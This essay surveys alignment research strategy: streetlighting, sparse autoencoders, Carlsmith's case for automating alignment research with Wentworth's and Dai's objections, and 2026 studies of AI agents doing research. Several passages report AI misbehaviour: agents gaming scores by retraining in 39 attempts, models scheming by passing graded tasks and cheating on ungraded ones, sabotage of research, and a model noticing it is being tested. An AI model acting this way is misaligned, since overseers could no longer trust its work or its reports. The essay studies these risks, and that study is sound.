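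Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, though for somewhat different purposes. In 2025 Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that they are better for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. For a known concept such as harmful intent, people can collect examples and train a probe. Later that year, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to look for unexpected changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that features related to suspecting it was being tested had become more active during training. In December Google DeepMind released new autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models, while its interpretability team said it would judge its research by progress on practical test tasks. By the start of 2026, researchers saw sparse autoencoders as one tool among several rather than the main hope for understanding a whole network.

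Wentworth is less critical of interpretability than of most experimental work. Replying to a reader of *The Field of AI Alignment*, he wrote that the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as it seems to have. TsviBT was harsher. When someone said that interpretability researchers would get to the deeper problems later, he replied that this is what streetlighting looks like. Wentworth's complaint about interpretability is much like MIRI's complaint about agent foundations, since in both cases researchers have learned things that others can use, but perhaps not fast enough.

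### Evidence of streetlighting

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. Research on language models and interpretability were among the largest categories. If the guess of 10 to 20 people with original approaches to the whole problem were still right, they would be about 2 to 3% of the field. These figures are rough, and the people who made them may have defined the groups differently.

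An uneven distribution of research doesn't show that researchers are streetlighting. They might study language models because those experiments are more useful. To show streetlighting, someone would have to know how important the neglected problems are, which is what the two camps disagree about. Other fields have better evidence of streetlighting.

Thomas Stoeger and colleagues (2018) studied why biologists neglect most human genes. Roughly 2,000 of about 20,000 genes receive most of the attention. The researchers could largely predict the number of papers about a gene from its chemical, physical and biological properties. Many of these properties had made genes easier to study with the tools of earlier decades. Some neglected genes appear to matter for disease. Young scientists who worked on little-studied genes were about half as likely to become leaders of their own laboratories.

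That last finding resembles Wentworth's story, in which Alice leaves a hard problem while Bob's funders keep paying him. It shows that a real field can work this way, though it doesn't prove that the choice of gene caused the difference in careers. Biologists can also find important genes that nobody has studied in detail by scanning the DNA of thousands of patients for genes linked to a disease, whereas alignment researchers have no comparable way to find neglected problems.

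In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), Johannes Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the effect in an online experiment. Participants searched among projects whose values they didn't know, and the researchers sometimes told them the true value of one project. When that project was good but not the best, participants earned 17% less than with no information and were 54% less likely to find the best project.

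Accurate information can make people worse off. Suppose three projects are worth 10, 60 and 100 points, and someone chooses one each round, always taking the best expected score for that round. If they know only which project is worth 60, they will choose it every time, because the other two are worth 55 on average. If they don't know which project is which, they have a one in three chance of starting with the 60-point project and staying there. They have a two in three chance of finding the 100-point project, which the better-informed person never tries, either immediately or soon after starting with the worst one.

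Hoelzemann and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that in genetics, data on moderately promising genes delayed valuable discoveries by an average of 1.6 years. An alignment researcher could make the same mistake if a modestly useful experiment with language models kept them from trying something better. This can happen without anyone being foolish or dishonest, and without Carol flinching. Funders could reasonably respond by paying some people to explore problems that have produced no results yet.

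However, participants in the experiment could learn what an unknown project was worth by choosing it. Exploration was valuable because one person trying something new could reveal the best project. A researcher who spends three years studying what values are may not find out how much the project was worth. The experiment therefore supports exploring neglected problems most strongly when researchers have some way to recognize success or failure.

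## What people should work on when AI does the research that is easy to check

AI agents do a growing share of research, and they do best where a computer or a quick experiment can show whether they have succeeded. Someone who chooses a project for its quick feedback may therefore choose one that an AI will soon do faster and more cheaply. But if AI could also do the research that people find hard to check, alignment theory might progress fast enough to matter.

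Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that before anyone tries to align a superintelligence, people should aim to build an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, he reasons, they could also build this weaker system, which would do the remaining work much faster. Speed matters because AI may soon accelerate its own development, and human researchers are slow and few.

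### What people can evaluate

Carlsmith thinks the main obstacle, apart from AIs that deliberately sabotage the work, is that people may not be able to tell good alignment research from bad. People can judge some research just by checking whether a number improved, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Biologists and physicists make vaguer judgments about what an experiment means, but they keep correcting those judgments using new data and mathematics. In philosophy, or in forecasting the distant future, people mostly just think and argue. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research and thinks humans have a pretty weak record of evaluating it.

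Carlsmith's definition depends on how people check the work, not on the kind of thinking behind it. Einstein needed a great conceptual leap to reach relativity, but physicists could test the result, so Carlsmith doesn't count it. He does count ELK and logical induction, though logical induction seems borderline, since its inventors could prove whether their criterion had the properties they wanted.

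He thinks most experiments on language models are ordinary science, including the one in which training on insecure code made a model broadly misaligned. He is fairly optimistic about automating them because researchers can inspect and alter a network far more easily than a brain, experiments run at computer speed, and companies want to automate similar research anyway. People could then use huge numbers of automated experimenters to find out when to trust AI with conceptual research.

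### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a paper, from evaluating the process that produced it, such as the AI that wrote the paper and the way its developers trained it. In his example, a detective hears a detailed, consistent alibi from a suspect named Bob. The detective believes it partly because of the story itself and partly because the detective assumes Bob couldn't invent such a good one. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

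AI can help people evaluate outputs, for instance by splitting a long argument into pieces or by debating it in front of them. Automated experimenters could test how well this works. They might leave recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They might also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people find more of them with AI help.

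To evaluate the process, researchers have to learn how an AI behaves on tasks they can't grade. Suppose they can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 of difficulty but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence about level 3. They can also inspect the network for signs that it is trying to mislead them.

An AI that wants to deceive its developers could do well on level 2 and cheat on level 3. Carlsmith accepts this and says people would first have to prevent or detect such scheming. Even with an honest AI, the step from problems with known answers to a question like "What are values?" may be much bigger than the step from level 1 to level 2.

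Carlsmith expects that making superintelligence safe will take a lot of conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an automated researcher without major conceptual advances. One commenter suspected that this argument hid the difficulty by shifting work between what is needed to build the automated researcher and what is left for it to do. Carlsmith replied that readers could assume the AI has to be good enough to take over the research entirely, and that this wouldn't change his analysis much.

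### Faulty judges

Wei Dai, who has written about alignment for many years, replied that people can ultimately judge research on AI capabilities by objective measures such as revenue and, later, the production of chips and electricity, whereas alignment research depends on human judgment alone, which may be wrong. A company can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but perhaps not from a failure of alignment. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate, and no amount of work on automating alignment research would remove that risk. Dai concluded that society needs laws or norms to slow progress in capabilities.

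Carlsmith basically agreed. He thought it very possible that capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research, and he supports restraint whether or not anyone automates alignment research. This is a large concession, because his plan needs automated alignment research to keep up with capabilities research.

Another commenter thought he was underrating the conceptual work in ordinary science. The commenter had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. According to the commenter, one team had measured how long the chemical took to leave the gap between cells and assumed this was the reabsorption time. The commenter expected some alignment experiments to contain similar mistakes.

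Carlsmith answered that people could probably test this explanation once someone had thought of it. The commenter replied that this helps only with the ideas an AI offers. A person can usually check an AI's claim that a paper lacks a key idea if the AI names the idea, but can't check a claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought the same was true of asking an AI for a better network design, but he was looking for reasons why alignment would be harder to automate than other research. Dai had already given one, the lack of a second try, which Carlsmith's essay also mentions.

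### The ignorant client

Wentworth had made a more basic objection in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He began with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to an AI to be in the client's position, because they won't know what to ask for or be able to tell an expert's answer from a confident fool's.

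In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. The model only predicts what text would usually follow such a question. A colleague inspects the network and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good, so nobody tries to fix the problem. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

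This is a problem for both of Carlsmith's ways of evaluating research. The boss in the example checked the process, but only for deception. Wentworth's remedy is for people to become more expert in the difficult parts of aligning an AI much smarter than they are. He thinks even partial understanding would help.

A reviewer of the post replied that people can often understand an idea they could not have invented, so a client who knows less than the expert can still benefit from the arrangement. The reviewer thought this might work for a cautious company that moved one step at a time and had strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. A reckless company would probably follow its AI's advice even when that advice was reckless.

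How much the client gains depends on how often human reviewers accept bad work. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals on a difficult question and 10 of them are sound. The reviewers accept 90% of the sound proposals and some of the unsound ones.

| Share of unsound proposals that reviewers accept | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Chance that an accepted proposal is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
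| 0.5% | 9 | 5 | 65% |
| 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 20% | 9 | 198 | 4% |

If the AI wrote ten times as many proposals of the same quality, reviewers would have ten times as much to read and the percentages would stay the same. Training the AI to please reviewers could make things worse by teaching it to write unsound proposals that they accept.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives this as one reason why people may miss more errors in research by AIs than in research by humans, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. AIs also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, an AI might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one AI may also share a blind spot, so ten favorable studies could provide little more evidence than one.

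These AISI researchers point out that it is hard to check what an experiment on a weak model implies about a dangerous one. Automating the experiments would therefore give Ngo and Wentworth many more results to interpret, but it wouldn't settle their disagreement.

### What AI agents could do by late 2026

Some of the latest figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's own researchers use AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents finished the tasks its researchers gave them without anyone stepping in:

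| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These were tasks researchers chose to delegate, not a fixed test with an automatic score. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what to delegate. Success also varied a lot by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed 75% of complex tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. Up to August, OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

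In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI can choose good experiments. They wrote eight machine-learning problems, including one kind of alignment task, which was to make models resist adversarial prompts. A model or a human expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor, and a program scored the result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

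The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, though their final scores had improved much more slowly.

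For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and answers that are easy to verify. They gave the models these problems to work on, so TasteVal doesn't measure whether AI can answer Hamming's question about which problems are important.

AI agents have also done alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results.

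Every method received an automatic score based on three to five benchmarks. If a model scored 0.6 on a benchmark before training and 0.8 afterward, the method had closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined these fractions by multiplying them and taking a root, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

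For all ten behaviors, the top-scoring method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Wentworth warns about this mistake, and using several different measurements seems to have reduced it here.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the behaviors, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The gap may be due as much to the feedback loop as to the quality of the ideas. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

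The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. Another AI scored the models by holding conversations designed to bring out bad behavior.

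All of this depends on having a test. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and its agents worked only on failures that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues name ELK as an example of the harder kind of research. In ELK's SmartVault example, an agent could raise the ratings of the vault's videos without making the diamond any safer.

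A larger experiment suggests a similar limit. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, wrote and reviewed studies, mostly about small language models. The agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas.

Capabilities research has sped up, as Dai feared. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic's models improving 1.9 times as fast as before on clearly defined tasks, probably mostly because of help from AI.

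### Cheap proofs

AI has also changed the mathematical side of alignment theory. In October 2026 OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions that a computer can check. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, the sort of mistake a computer check catches. A theorist who can state a conjecture exactly may soon be able to get a proof or a counterexample cheaply.

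Choosing what to prove is still difficult. An AI could easily have proved the first version of ARC's matching sampling principle, which had a loophole, and nobody would have learned anything about networks from the proof. Easy proofs can also help people spot bad definitions, because a theorist can ask for the consequences of ten definitions and discard the definitions that lead to absurd results, though someone still has to recognize that the results are absurd.

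### Leaving the checkable questions or extending the checks

One conclusion is that people should move to questions without feedback and leave the rest to AI. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while their AI agents cost about $4 an hour to run. At those prices, a person who spends a year improving a benchmark score by hand is probably wasting their time. Wentworth's advice to learn the difficult parts also looks better if someone will soon have to judge thousands of AI proposals about them.

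The case for moving people to the hard part is weakest where it assumes they will keep an advantage in ideas. Carlsmith already found AI models helpful with philosophy in 2025. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. If AI becomes good at conceptual research, people who moved to the hard part will be competing with it again, this time without an agreed way to tell whose work is better.

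Carlsmith, like Bowkis and colleagues, puts more weight on finding ways to check the questions that people can't yet check. Bowkis and colleagues would do this by learning to predict how AI behaves on tasks nobody can grade, or by breaking those tasks into parts that people can grade. They warn that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share a mistake. A better method would also help people judge human theorists, so it would be useful even if automation stalled.

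I think this is the better default for someone who has no strong idea about the hard part, but it doesn't replace understanding the hard part. Suppose a team wants to test whether AI help lets people find flaws in definitions of a goal. The team needs definitions that look right but are wrong, and only someone who has worked on the question for a long time can write convincing ones. One commenter who supports automation similarly argued for doing alignment research by hand now because it puts people in a better position to automate it later.

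Alignment theorists could use their own abandoned proposals to test whether an AI can find mistakes. Published proposals are of limited use for this, because the AI may have read the refutations during training. Theorists could therefore keep a private record of ideas that seemed right for months and then failed, and why each one failed. An AI that found those reasons unaided would deserve some trust on similar questions, though not on flaws that the theorists have never noticed themselves.
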